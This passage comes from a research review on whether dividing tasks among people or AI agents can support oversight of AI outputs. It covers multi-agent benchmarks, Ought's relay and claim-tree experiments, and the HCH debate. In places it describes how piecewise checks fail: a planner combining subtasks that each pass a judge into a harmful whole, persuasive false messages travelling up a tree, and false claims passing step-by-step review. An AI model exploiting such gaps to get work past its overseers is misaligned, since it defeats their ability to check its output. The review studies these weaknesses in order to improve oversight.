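where s<sub>solo</sub> is the average score of one model with everything and s<sub>pair</sub> is the average score of the two copies. Each average comes from 50 attempts, and the single model could revise its answer once, so that the pair wouldn't be the only one to get a second look.

All eleven models did worse in pairs on average. The weakest lost about half of their success, and more capable models lost steadily less. The loss was largest for spatial puzzles, where two agents may count rows from different corners of the map. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken, so the loss may be smaller now.

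Sun and colleagues traced the failures to four habits. Agents stated things that neither of them had been told, didn't ask their partner for missing facts, didn't put both halves together before answering, and accepted the partner's answer without working it out again. Instructing the agents to avoid all four habits recovered a substantial part of the loss, so the loss came partly from how they talked to each other, which a designer can improve. But the puzzles were designed to be easy for one model, so a second agent had almost nothing to add, and the experiment didn't measure what might be gained by dividing the work.

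Even a single worker can do worse when instructions arrive in pieces, though all of them eventually arrive. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) cites research in which models did substantially worse when they received their instructions over several turns of a conversation than when they received them all at once.

Code gives a more realistic test, because programs are long and people do divide them. In *The Specification Gap* (2026), agents that wrote separate parts of a program scored 25 to 30 percentage points below a single agent, even with full specifications. The comparison was partly unfair, because the single agent could see how the program stored its data and the others had to guess. In a further experiment, the need to coordinate lowered scores by 16 to 20 points and the missing information lowered them by 11 to 15. For example,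 one agent might store records in a list while another expected a dictionary, so their parts would clash even if each was good code. But the experiment forced particular data structures on the agents, so it may exaggerate how often such clashes would happen. The divided agents did better in about 14% of tasks, where the structure they had to use happened to suit the task.

*CooperBench* (2026) compares two coding agents that each add a feature to the same software with one agent that adds both. With every model, the pairs succeeded less often than the single agent. Success also fell as teams grew, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. The gap between one agent and two was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. On easy tasks, the agents may have had effort to spare for coordination.

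### Sequential work and equal budgets

Several agents usually use more computation than one, which may explain any improvement. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) tries to correct for this by matching the total number of rounds of work. It compares a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. On financial analysis, every kind of team scored 57% to 81% higher than the single agent. On PlanCraft, a set of Minecraft crafting tasks, every kind scored 39% to 70% lower, and the teams whose agents worked independently had the largest drop.

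The crafting tasks are strictly sequential, because each step uses what the previous step made. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) explains why this is a problem, using a bug in a program as an example. Someone has to interpret the failed test, find the cause and write the repair. One agent that does all three already knows what it found in the first step. Three agents also need two handovers, and they gain nothing unless one of them has an observation or skill the others lack. The argument fits the PlanCraft results, but nobody measured the overhead of a handover in those experiments.

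Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, set equal limits on thinking tokens, the pieces of text a model produces while it works out an answer. They used questions that need several facts in a chain, such as the birthplace of the director of a certain film. Their theoretical argument starts from the data processing inequality, a result in information theory. If Y is the right answer, C is all the material and M is a message that an agent writes from that material, then

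I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't reveal more about the answer than the material behind it. One agent with everything therefore has the advantage, provided that it can use everything it has.

The measured differences were small in the averages that *PACE* (2026) calculates for each budget. The single agent led by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points with 1,000 to 10,000 thinking tokens, and by about one point with 500. The team led by almost eight points with 100 tokens, but that limit cut both off before they had finished reasoning. Dividing the work on these questions mostly wasted effort and did little damage.

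Dividing work can also add ways to fail. In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (2026), one stage planned how to operate a computer and another carried out the plan. Some plans were in a format the second stage couldn't use. Generating more plans to choose from recovered part of the loss, but a single agent still did better and used far fewer tokens.

### Stories by several models

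Fiction is the closest match to the original claim about crowds, but the results disagree. *CollabStory* (2024) had several language models write a story in turn and found no significant change in quality as the number of authors rose, though its automatic measures may miss plot contradictions, such as a dead character reappearing. In *CuriousTogether* (2026), agents that represent different countries also take turns. Their best stories were richer and more surprising than anything the single agent wrote. Others introduced new characters with little connection to the earlier story, and some consecutive turns shared no meaningful words. Fantasy and science fiction gained the least, because every writer must follow the rules of the invented world. These findings come from the researchers' own readings of the stories, and they did not count how often each thing happened.

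Systems that divide the work into planning and writing avoid some of this loss. *MM-StoryAgent* (2025) compares children's stories that a model wrote directly with stories that it outlined first. An automatic grader gave them nearly the same average score for coherence, about 4.40 for the direct stories and 4.35 for the outlined ones, and the outlined stories scored better on qualities such as warmth. *CreAgentive* (2025) reports a larger benefit. Human readers gave its team of agents 8.28 for quality, higher than the same underlying model writing alone and higher than *Agents' Room*.

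But a system that plans and then writes usually uses more computation than a single request, and none of these story comparisons limits computation as strictly as Tran and Kiela's. *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (2026) has the same problem. Its stories scored higher after each round between a writer and an editor, but they might have improved as much if one model had revised its own work as many times.

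The successful systems also let their agents see much of the story. An editor reads all of it, and a planner decides the plot before anyone writes a scene. *From Personas to Plot* (2026) assigns each character to a separate agent and keeps a shared record of the state of the story, roughly like the working memory in Chorus. None of these experiments tests the closest equivalent of ordinary microtasks, in which six agents would each write one scene with no knowledge of the others.

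### When dividing helps

Language models also do worse work when a task is divided, and they aren't tired or badly paid, so crowd workers' circumstances can't be the whole explanation. Those circumstances affected the comparisons mostly by weakening the undivided baseline. People who would supply one fact for a few cents wouldn't research a whole table of cars, and workers who handled a chat alone left the conversation.

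A model has a similar limit, because it can become less reliable as the material it has to read grows. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) treats the chance of failure at each step as depending on the amount of material and the amount of thinking. Splitting a task gives each agent less material, but handovers add their own errors. The same division can therefore be a mistake for a short document and sensible for a long one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a task has ten steps that must all succeed. A single agent that fails 2% of the time at each step finishes correctly in 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or 82%, of attempts. Ten agents with less to read might each fail only 1% of the time, but if each of the nine handovers goes wrong 3% of the time, they succeed in 0.99<sup>10</sup> × 0.97<sup>9</sup>, or 69%. If the document is so long that the single agent fails 10% of the time at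 each step, its success rate drops to 35%, well below that of the same ten agents.

How much a handover harms the work depends on what the next worker needs to know. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* cites a system that completed a task of a million steps without an error by giving out one step at a time, so dividing a long chain of steps isn't always bad. A player who takes over a chess game midway needs little more than the position on the board, but a writer who takes over a novel may need a remark from chapter one, and the previous writer may not have known it would matter.

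Overseers want subquestions mainly for outputs that are too long or difficult for one person to check, where division could help most. Some of their checks would resemble the receipt. If an AI's report has forty citations, forty people can each look one up, and a program can count the errors. Checking whether the report's budget is consistent with its timetable is more like the puzzle with half a map each. Unlike the coding agents, the assessors can't make incompatible choices about what goes in the report. But they can still fail to ask for a fact that only another assessor has, or accept another assessor's answer without checking it.

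## Programming in ten-minute turns, and the dispute over crowd evidence

Ought ran an experiment with a game called Relay Programming to explore whether people can solve hard problems in small pieces. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that take some insight and a short program to solve. One of the simpler puzzles is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers.

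Between September and November 2018, 103 programmers volunteered to play. The first player got the puzzle, made notes in a shared document and started writing code. After ten minutes, a second player who had not seen any of the work before took over the notes and code. The turns continued this way until somebody computed the right answer.

### What the players managed

The players started 40 puzzles and solved four, in a total of 48 hours of work. Ought estimated that a player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The players spent an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, so people working alone might have solved most of the 40 in the same time.

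That comparison is too harsh on the relay, because the players spread their turns unevenly. Only 25 puzzles had more than five players. The other 15 got fifty minutes at most, and a single programmer might not have finished those either. The puzzles that Ought describes in detail went like this:

| Puzzle | Turns | Time at ten minutes a turn | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize Strings | 3 | 30 minutes | Solved |
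| Empty Chairs | 7 | 70 minutes | Unsolved, with significant progress |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 | 130 minutes | Unsolved, but off by only 0.00000001 |
| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 | 410 minutes | Unsolved |

The last of these took more than four times as long as Ought's upper estimate for one person. It probably failed because of a single faulty line of code, which was still there when the last player finished. The puzzle is about numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and in which neighbouring digits differ by one, such as 9876543210. The program recorded which digits each number had used, but the faulty line marked the first digit as unused, so the program would have rejected 9876543210 for lacking a 9.

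Anyone who took over after the bug appeared could see the line, but they lacked the time to understand a complicated program well enough to doubt it. Someone asked only to check whether that line did what it was supposed to do might have found the mistake in a few minutes, so more division could have helped in this case.

The notes also caused trouble. One player remembered opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading it. The same player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. A player can write that test without knowing the puzzle, but usually has to know the puzzle to find a bug, because that requires understanding both what the code does and what it is for.

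Before anyone had played, one AI safety researcher predicted that a puzzle that takes one person five hours would take a relay over fifty times as long, or about 1,500 turns. He also guessed that on easier puzzles someone would eventually ignore the notes and work out the answer alone. According to a second-hand account from a participant, this tended to happen, and usually the same person did it. If so, the relay contributed little to some of the four solutions. Prize Strings seems to be an exception, since Ought reports that its players built quickly on each other's work.

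Ought said only that a relay of inexperienced players is "probably" less efficient than ordinary programming, because it had made no rigorous comparison. Players might also improve with practice, and some had already begun to label their notes so that others could tell which parts to skip.

Ought also divided the game's work by time. Players could split a puzzle into subquestions if they were able to, but they didn't have to, and everyone could see all the notes and code. In 2019 Ought moved on to Mosaic, software that arranges subquestions in a tree and shows each person only one of them. If factored cognition works because of that structure, the relay provides little evidence about it.

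In 2022, Ought wrote that choosing a task for its early experiments had been about as hard as choosing the method. When an experiment failed, Ought could not easily tell whether the method was wrong or the task needed to be simpler. The findings "seemed brittle and highly dependent on assumptions about the task".

### Small programming tasks with a designer

A later experiment made the comparison that Ought didn't. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming*, Aghayi and LaToza randomly assigned 28 developers to two ways of building part of an online shop. Fourteen each worked alone in an ordinary programming environment. The other fourteen worked in two crowds of seven, on microtasks such as adding one behaviour to one function. Everyone worked for four hours, and a panel of experienced developers rated the code without knowing which group had written it.

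Code quality did not differ significantly. Each crowd developer produced roughly a quarter less than a developer working alone, but a crowd of seven produced 5.76 times as much as one person. The experiment didn't include an ordinary team of seven, which would presumably also have lost some time to coordination.

Divided work did much better here than in the relay, and two differences may explain why. The first is time. Developers in the crowds took 44 minutes on average to join the project and submit their first contribution, compared with 164 minutes for those working alone. Even 44 minutes is more than four turns in the relay, where a player had ten minutes to read the puzzle, catch up and contribute.

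The second difference is that somebody had planned the division. In the kind of system Aghayi and LaToza describe, a client defines the program's data types and the points where other software connects to it before the crowd starts. The coding agents in *The Specification Gap* clashed over these same choices. Aghayi and LaToza did not measure how much work the planning takes, so their result supports only the claim that people can write functions separately once somebody who understands the whole program has decided how the functions fit together.

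### Humans consulting humans

Researchers disagree about whether evidence of this kind applies to AI oversight at all. Much of the disagreement is about an idealised system called HCH.

Ought introduces the idea with a thought experiment. Suppose you have 15 minutes to answer a question about a field of physics you have never heard of. You probably can't learn enough in time. You could do a lot more if you could hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each but work so fast that their answers arrive immediately. If each copy has 100 copies too, there are 10,000 at the second level and a million at the third.

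HCH (a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH") is this process continued without limit. *Humans Consulting HCH* calls it the best available precisely specified model of "a human's enlightened judgment", but also a pretty problematic one. HCH matters to oversight because iterated amplification would approach it with unlimited computing power. If HCH would give bad answers, a perfect version of amplification would too.

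What HCH would be like depends on who sits in the tree, and there are at least three ways to picture it:

- **Mechanical Turk.** Bob is a crowd worker. He sees one question, thinks briefly, and either answers it or asks other workers subquestions. The case for trusting the system is that Bob means well, thinks like a human being and writes messages that other people can read.
- **A lookup table.** Alice leads a team of safety researchers who write down 100 million questions that are meant to cover all human reasoning. For each one they also write the subquestions to ask and a bit of code to combine the answers. No one exercises any judgement once the table is finished, so the case for trusting it rests on the team's knowledge and tests.
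- **An overseer's manual.** Alice's team studies how to divide questions well and writes a manual. Bob learns it, follows it, and has his work monitored. He takes the place of a table that would be too long to write, much as a translator can turn any ten-word English sentence into German without a list of all such sentences.

The relay players most resembled Bob the crowd worker. They were skilled but had no manual and no practice, so we might learn little from their failures about people who have both. Ought calls the resemblance between factored cognition and crowdsourcing superficial, but still considers crowdsourcing a useful source of evidence.

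But the manual moves the hard part of the work to Alice's team, who have to know how to divide questions that nobody has asked yet. One attraction of putting people in the tree was that they could deal with problems the designers hadn't foreseen. Bob can still do this a little, since he can understand a question with a typo that the table couldn't handle. But if he sees only a sentence or two, he can't notice much else. The experiments with crowds don't show that such a manual is possible, only that its absence might explain some of the failures.

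### Would copies do better than colleagues?

Sceptics say that we already know how well people divide mental work, because companies try it every day. Ten engineers can design a better device than one, but they do it by constantly explaining things to each other, until each understands much of what the others do. Sometimes the best way to fix a problem with a laser is to change the software, which somebody who knew only about lasers wouldn't think of. If a hundred people with a tenth of the time each replaced the ten engineers, the project would probably fail.

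On this view, an AI system that imitates people will divide problems as badly as people do. In a very large tree, somebody far down might also ignore their subquestion and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive enough, others will pass it up whether or not it is true. With enough people in the tree, there will be many such messages, and the ones that reach the top will be those that people find hardest not to pass on, even if nobody has bad intentions.

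Defenders of factored cognition reply that employees have different interests and compete for credit, whereas copies of one AI system might not. They add that copies are cheap, so a system can use many more coordinators than a company can. A company also has to train each new employee in its procedures, but a developer could work out a careful procedure once and give it to every copy. And if each copy asks two subquestions, a hundred rounds of amplification approximate a tree of about 2<sup>100</sup> copies, a 31-digit number far larger than the size of any human organisation.

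Size is the least convincing of these. Organisations tend to get harder to run as they grow, and nobody has given much reason to think that the trend reverses at some enormous size. Shared interests should help, but they don't remove the problem, because people who trust each other still don't know each other's circumstances. During the pandemic, the members of one shared house trusted each other to be honest but still spent hours every week negotiating what each of them could do. They only stopped arguing when they agreed that anyone could do anything, provided they paid the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection they took on. They could now tell from the price how much a risk mattered to everybody else, which they hadn't been able to learn from good intentions.

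The argument from a reusable procedure is better, and at least one prominent sceptic accepts it. Researchers could test it with people now by giving one group a well-designed method and time to practise, then comparing that group's results with those of a group like the relay players. Aghayi and LaToza's experiment comes close to this test, because its tasks, tools and reviews followed a design. But the design was for writing functions, and a method for dividing arbitrary questions would be much harder to find.

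Nobody in this dispute denies that some problems divide well. Assembly lines divide manufacturing work, and even sceptics are fairly hopeful about mathematics. But sceptics argue that a general method has to divide every subproblem it meets, and that one it can't divide may be enough to ruin the answer. Suppose a task leads to 300 subproblems, each with an independent 99% chance of dividing well. The chance that all of them divide well is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%.

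The argument is strong against using HCH to solve the whole problem of making AI safe, but weaker against oversight. An assessor who can't divide a question can say so, and the overseers can then give it to an expert, ask the AI for a simpler design, or decline to use the output. This might be expensive, but it needn't be dangerous. The danger comes from questions that seem to divide well but don't, because every assessor then gives a confident answer and nobody knows that anything is missing.

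### One contradiction is enough

Another possible reason for optimism, which has some merit, is that overseers have to judge work, not produce it. A writer has to make all the parts of a story consistent, while a critic can reject it for one contradiction.

But the critic still needs to see the two conflicting passages together. In *The Blue Elephant*, someone has to connect the mother's death with the scene where she hands over the peanuts. Judging has an advantage only after someone has made that connection, which is harder when the story is divided among readers.

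According to *Exploring Microtask Crowdsourcing as a Means of Fault Localization*, requesters tend to split software work along existing boundaries, such as those between functions. This is convenient, but a fault in how two functions fit together lies in neither function, so the requester has to think of a separate task to check the connection.

Ought gives an example of how subquestions could bring the right passages together. A medical trial is double-blind if neither the participants nor the researchers know who is getting the real treatment. To find out whether a trial was double-blind, Ought suggests asking about each group separately. The question about participants leads to the question of whether there was a placebo, which leads to a search for paragraphs related to placebos. The final question, asked about each paragraph, is whether it states that there was a placebo.

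An assessor can easily answer the last question without knowing anything else about the trial. The difficulty has moved to the search for relevant paragraphs. Suppose page 3 says the participants didn't know what they were taking, and page 11 mentions, perhaps without using the word "placebo", that the real drug turned their tongues blue. A person who reads the whole paper might realise that the participants could tell what they were taking, but a search for paragraphs about placebos could easily miss page 11. A subquestion about whether the drug had any noticeable effects would help, if somebody thought to ask it.

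Sometimes a document conflicts with something that isn't written in it. A business owner may not realise that an ordinary-looking clause in a contract gives away something she cares about, and her lawyer may not know that she cares about it. Both could check the draft honestly and approve it. Sceptics expect that an owner with legal training would get a better contract than the pair would. This is plausible, but they support it with experience rather than measurements.

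Also, the asymmetry helps only with rejection. One fault is enough to reject a work, but to approve it the overseers need to know that it has no serious faults anywhere, including between the parts. Clean reports on single parts can't establish this, however many there are.

Rejecting a work for any reported fault also lets false alarms add up. If 100 assessors each check a sound report and each wrongly objects 1% of the time, independently of the others, the report passes with probability 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. A more sensible procedure would have someone who can see more of the report recheck any passage that draws an objection. That person would have to read only the flagged passages and whatever they refer to.

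### Good parts and a bad whole

Some proposals simply assume that the parts will fit. Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025), in *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, do this openly. They want people to keep control over AI systems whose complete solutions are too complicated for anyone to judge. In their proposal, a very capable "planner" model divides a hard task into subtasks. A second AI, with roughly human ability and training in human values, solves each subtask and scores the solution. The planner then puts the pieces together and receives a reward:

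reward = V(X, S) + Σ r<sub>i</sub>

V(X, S) is the score from a program that checks whether S, the complete solution, is a correct answer to the task X. Each r<sub>i</sub> is the human-level AI's score for one piece. The training therefore checks the whole solution, but only for correctness. The formula adds up the scores for human values piece by piece and has no term for how the pieces affect each other.

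Mai and colleagues illustrate the risk themselves. An AI agent has to book dinner for a group and can use three harmless subtasks: ask a person which restaurants they like, find a restaurant that everybody likes, and book a table. The same three subtasks can make up a good program, which asks everyone, finds the overlap and makes one booking, or a bad one, which books a table at every restaurant that anyone mentions and looks for the overlap afterwards.

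If four friends each name three restaurants, the bad program makes twelve bookings. It might still pass a test of correctness, because if they all like one restaurant, the program has booked it four times and the group has a table there. An assessor who looked only at the code for booking a table would find nothing wrong with it.

The hope is that the planner will learn from the scores for the pieces what people want from the whole. Mai and colleagues call this "part-to-complete generalization" and say that it is likely to hold to some extent. They support this by analogy with weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model that learns from a weaker one's judgements can pick up the intention behind them. But there the weaker model, even if it makes mistakes, judges the same kind of task that the strong model has to do. Here the scores for the pieces may not show at all that people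 prefer one booking to twelve. A capable planner would probably know that people don't want twelve tables, but it would have learned this from its other training rather than from the scores.

They also argue that a planner would find it hard to cheat through how it combines the pieces, since every piece must still satisfy the human-level judge. Their own example suggests otherwise, because the bad program satisfies the judge on all three pieces. Mai and colleagues report no experiments of their own, but they say clearly that the assumption needs testing. They propose having non-experts give feedback on parts of specialised tasks, then checking how good the complete solutions are.

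They suggest three ways to make the assumption safer. One is to restrict how the planner may combine the pieces. A rule against putting one loop inside another would block the bad dinner program as they wrote it, but it would still allow a program with a single loop that books each person's favourite restaurant as soon as that person names it, making up to four bookings.

Another suggestion is to avoid making the subtasks too small. If each piece is trivial, all the difficulty lies in combining them, and nobody judges that step. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to make oversight easier by dividing questions more finely. Smaller questions are easier to answer, but past some point they cover less of what the overseers wanted to know.

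Finally, the human-level AI could read a summary of the complete solution. It would see the problem at once if it read that the program books every restaurant anyone likes. But it might instead read that the program collects everyone's preferences and reserves a table that suits the whole group, which would also be true of the bad program.

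## Judging arguments about film reviews one step at a time

Mai and colleagues left it to others to test whether good judgements of the parts add up to a good judgement of the whole. Ought had already tried something similar in 2019, when it stopped asking human participants to solve problems in pieces and had them judge finished answers in pieces instead, which it called factored evaluation. Ought explained in *What we do and why* (2019) that checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku, and that solving anything interesting in pieces had needed enormous numbers of subquestions.

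### Arguments that never finished

The first version used album reviews from the music site Pitchfork. A judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters of the much longer review. Two experts had read all of it. One defended the right answer, and the other tried to trick the judge into accepting a wrong one. Neither could lie about what the text said. The judge could ask up to six questions, and for each question a new judge had to decide, by the same method, which expert's reply was honest.

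One argument grew to 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, ran for over two months, and never reached a verdict. Ought had expected good strategies for asking questions to emerge as people tried to win. Few such strategies emerged, and Ought concluded that a small number of people would have to concentrate on developing them. This fits the view, from the dispute over HCH, that the people in such a system need a well-designed manual. At that point Ought had not shown that factored evaluation worked reliably.

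The next experiment used one of the more promising strategies, which was to ask the experts for a complete argument in a standard format before judging began. This fixes the size of the argument in advance.

### Claim trees

Ought published the results in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a randomly chosen Roger Ebert film review and wrote a "root claim" about it. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false. One root claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations.

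The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, by building a claim tree, in which subclaims supported the root claim and quotes from the review supported each subclaim. A second expert, who had also read the review, added rebuttals to each step. The rebuttals could only be quotes, which might show, for instance, that the first expert had taken a passage out of context.

Each claim came in three versions:

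- **Depth 0:** the root claim alone.
- **Depth 1:** the root claim with supporting quotes and rebuttal quotes, which makes one step.
- **Depth 2:** the root claim, its subclaims, and the quotes for and against, which makes 4.2 steps on average.

Each judge saw one step and never saw the review. At depth 2, some judges read a subclaim with its quotes and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others read the root claim with its subclaims, assumed the subclaims were true, and estimated how likely that made the root claim. In debate, the judge usually sees the whole exchange.

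At least four people judged every step, and Ought combined their estimates by taking a percentile. For example, if four judges say 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%. A step counted as valid if the combined estimate was above a chosen threshold. Ought then applied a weakest-link rule, classifying the root claim as true only if every step was valid, so one invalid step was enough to reject the whole tree.

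### Eleven accepted claims

Ought built 51 trees and had enough judgements to analyse 49 of them, 24 with true root claims and 25 with false ones. It collected 2,722 judgements, of which 1,552 were about the 207 steps in the depth-2 trees.

People who saw only the root claim did no better than chance at judging whether it was true. Their median estimate was 50% for true and false claims alike, and when they had to choose, they got 20 of 51 right.

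Ought cared most about not accepting false claims. For each depth, it looked for the percentile and threshold that let through the most true claims while keeping precision above 80%. Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true, and recall is the share of true claims that the method accepts. The counts for depths 0 and 1 include all 51 trees:

| Version | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
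|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Depth 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Depth 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

In the top row, judges with no evidence reached perfect precision because Ought chose the settings after seeing the data and only two claims were accepted. This is a reason to be cautious about the other rows. The precision of 0.91 at depth 2 is based on only eleven accepted claims, and calling all 49 claims false would have given an accuracy of 0.51.

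Ought also reports three other settings for depth 2:

| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Only taking the 1st percentile of the judges' estimates gave high precision. When seven or eight people judge a step, that is almost exactly the lowest estimate, so the weakest-link rule applied to the judges as well as the steps. A tree had about 32 judgements on average, and one very low estimate could give the whole tree a low score.

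This harsh rule helped because the judges believed claims too easily. Their average estimates were mostly above 50%, even for claims the experts had deliberately made false. If most judges believe a bad step, the doubts of the one who doesn't are useful. But the rule also gives steps with more judges more chances to fail, and the number of judges varied from step to step.

Depth 1 is the closest the experiment came to having judges assess an undivided argument. It has a single step, so each judge saw the claim together with all the evidence the experts had picked. Dividing the argument at depth 2 led to one more true claim and one fewer false claim being accepted. Even this small advantage may not come from the division, because some depth-2 judges could read more text and the experts were told to write claims that suited depth-2 trees. So dividing the argument had no clear effect. At both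 depths, most true claims failed, and judges saw only a few hundred characters from a review that might run to 5,000.

### The cost of rejecting on one weak step

False alarms add up under a weakest-link rule, as they would for a report with 100 assessors. If judges wrongly reject 10% of sound steps, independently of each other, a true claim with four steps has a 66% chance of being accepted (0.9<sup>4</sup>), and one with 20 steps has a 12% chance (0.9<sup>20</sup>). To accept 90% of true claims with 20 steps, the judges could wrongly reject only about one sound step in 200.

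Ought hoped to show that deeper trees are more reliable. But adding steps doesn't necessarily make an accepted claim any more trustworthy. Say the tree for a false claim has one bad step among its n steps, and judges catch that step half the time. The false claim passes with probability

0.5 × 0.9<sup>n−1</sup>,

which is 36% for four steps and 7% for 20. This looks like progress, except that the true claims have become rarer by the same factor. If half of all claims are true, then 64% of the accepted ones are true at either length. A longer tree improves on this only if its smaller steps are easier to judge, or if a false claim needs more bad steps to fill a longer tree.

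Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out a more general version of this trade-off. A person reviews a claim by an AI, rejects it at the first failed check, and accepts it after enough passes. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and c the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly. A false claim then passes with probability at most

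q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

Each check the claim passes multiplies a running score by 1/q̄, and the reviewer accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the tolerated risk of accepting a false claim. If q is 0.9, c is 0.99 and δ is 5%, the claim has to pass 29 checks. Even if the AI answers every question properly, the theorem guarantees a true claim only a 0.99<sup>29</sup>, or about 75%, chance of being accepted.

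This guarantee requires a known limit on q that holds whatever the AI answers. In Zhang and colleagues' example of a conference schedule, the organiser lists every requirement before questioning the AI, including one for each pair of sessions that share a speaker or a room. The organiser then picks requirements at random, so a schedule with a conflict has a known chance of failing each check. In Ought's trees, the expert who argued for the claim also chose the steps, so nobody could calculate how often a false claim would contain a step that looked wrong.

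### What a short quote leaves out

Ought examined the trees that gave the wrong result with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It lists nine false claims that passed and twelve true ones that failed.

One false claim was that "the film features a group of high-school activists". The supporting quotes called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and described "a movie about slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, and the review mentions, for example, that one of them is a college graduate. But the words "kids" and "brats" alone suggest teenagers. Ought writes the problem like this, where S is the false claim, q is the quote and t is the full text of the review:

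P(S | q) > 0.6

P(S | q, t) < 0.1

Someone who sees only the quote is right, on that evidence, to think the claim is probably true, even though the whole review shows that it is almost certainly false.

The rebuttal was supposed to close this gap, but it was limited to 200 characters. Sometimes a 300-character quote would have been enough, while in other cases the relevant remarks were scattered through the review. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability that the activists are in high school starts at 60% and each scattered remark halves the odds. Four remarks would lower the probability to 9%. If the rebuttal has room for only one, the probability is still 43%, and a judge could easily let the claim through.

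Irony and figurative language caused similar trouble for Ought's judges, since the literal meaning of a quote can be the wrong one. Other people have this difficulty too. *Humans Require Context to Infer Ironic Intent* (Wallace, Choe and colleagues, 2014) found that people who label text for irony often need to see its context.

Other evidence doesn't fit in a quote because it is spread across several sentences. A review might spend two paragraphs describing the scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word. Ought prints a paragraph about Ruth, who puts up with a racist at the nursing home where she works, a truck belching smoke in traffic, and a stranger in a bar who spoils the plot of her book. The paragraph as a whole suggests that the reviewer likes the film, though no single sentence reveals much about its quality. An expert who tries to prove this with short quotes will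 have a weak case, even though the claim is true. In the formula for the quality of a story, the reviewer's tone would be a high-order term, which depends on many parts at once.

The judges also overlooked missing evidence. One false claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. Its subclaims included that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. None of the subclaims connected the excitement to the politics, though they sounded like good support. The reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history.

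The isolation of the judges only partly explains this mistake. Whoever judged that step could see the claim and all its subclaims and could have spotted the gap, just as readers of all of *The Blue Elephant* could have spotted the contradiction about the mother. Knowing the review would still have helped, because a reader might have remembered what the excitement was about. The second expert did know the review but couldn't point out the gap, because rebuttals had to be quotes and a quote couldn't show that something was missing. Ought proposed letting experts write rebuttals in their own words, which would easily fix this particular problem.

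### Faults in the trees themselves

Many trees also had ordinary defects that had little to do with dividing the judgement. Ought lists the causes for each tree, and the lists overlap:

- Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false claims that passed. For five of the eight, Ought lists no problem with the root claim or the rebuttals, though it considers most of the steps too complex.
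- Ambiguous or figurative language contributed to three of the nine. All three also had a badly chosen rebuttal or a root claim that may not have been false.
- Indirect evidence, as in the paragraph about Ruth, contributed to six of the twelve true claims that failed. In only one of them was it the sole cause.
- Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed substantially to eight of the twelve.

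The failures most like those of divided creative work, where meaning depends on the whole text, therefore hardly ever occurred alone. They show that short quotes can mislead a careful judge, but not how often this would happen with well-built trees. The evidence is stronger for the overlooked gaps, which a judge could have caught without reading more of the review.

The judges also disagreed widely about the same steps. Ought thinks its instructions may have been unclear, and suggests starting with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic. Ought's employees wrote the root claims, knew the purpose of the experiment, and picked claims that a small tree could support. The results might have been worse for claims that need a longer chain of inference.

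### Readers who saw the whole text

The experts who supplied the correct answers had read the whole review. No group of ordinary participants did so with the same amount of time, so the experiment has no baseline for undivided work. If such a group had got 95% of the claims right, dividing the work would have greatly reduced accuracy, whereas if it had got 70% right, most of the errors would have come from hard or badly worded claims. Reading a review takes a few minutes, so this group would have been easy to add. Ought used the reviews as a stand-in for material that a judge couldn't read or understand, but the comparison would still have shown how much the restriction lowered accuracy.

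*Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018) describes a similar comparison, in which professional translators judged human and machine translations. They had no significant preference when judging the accuracy of single sentences, but they preferred the human translations when judging entire documents. This shift appeared even within individual translators' ratings.

*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes a machine translation of a Chinese news article that rendered a festival's name in two different ways in consecutive sentences. A rater who saw only the second sentence had little reason to object to "2016 Python Cultural Festival", but one who saw both could tell that something was wrong.

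Raters can still score one sentence at a time if they can see the rest of the document. *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (2021) compares two ways of collecting ratings in large translation contests. Raters agreed more about documents when they had scored the sentences with the whole text visible, and the average of the sentence scores then came reasonably close to the document score. This suggests that hiding the rest of the text does more harm than asking about one sentence at a time, though the two methods came from different years' contests, so other differences may have contributed.

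### Language models as judges

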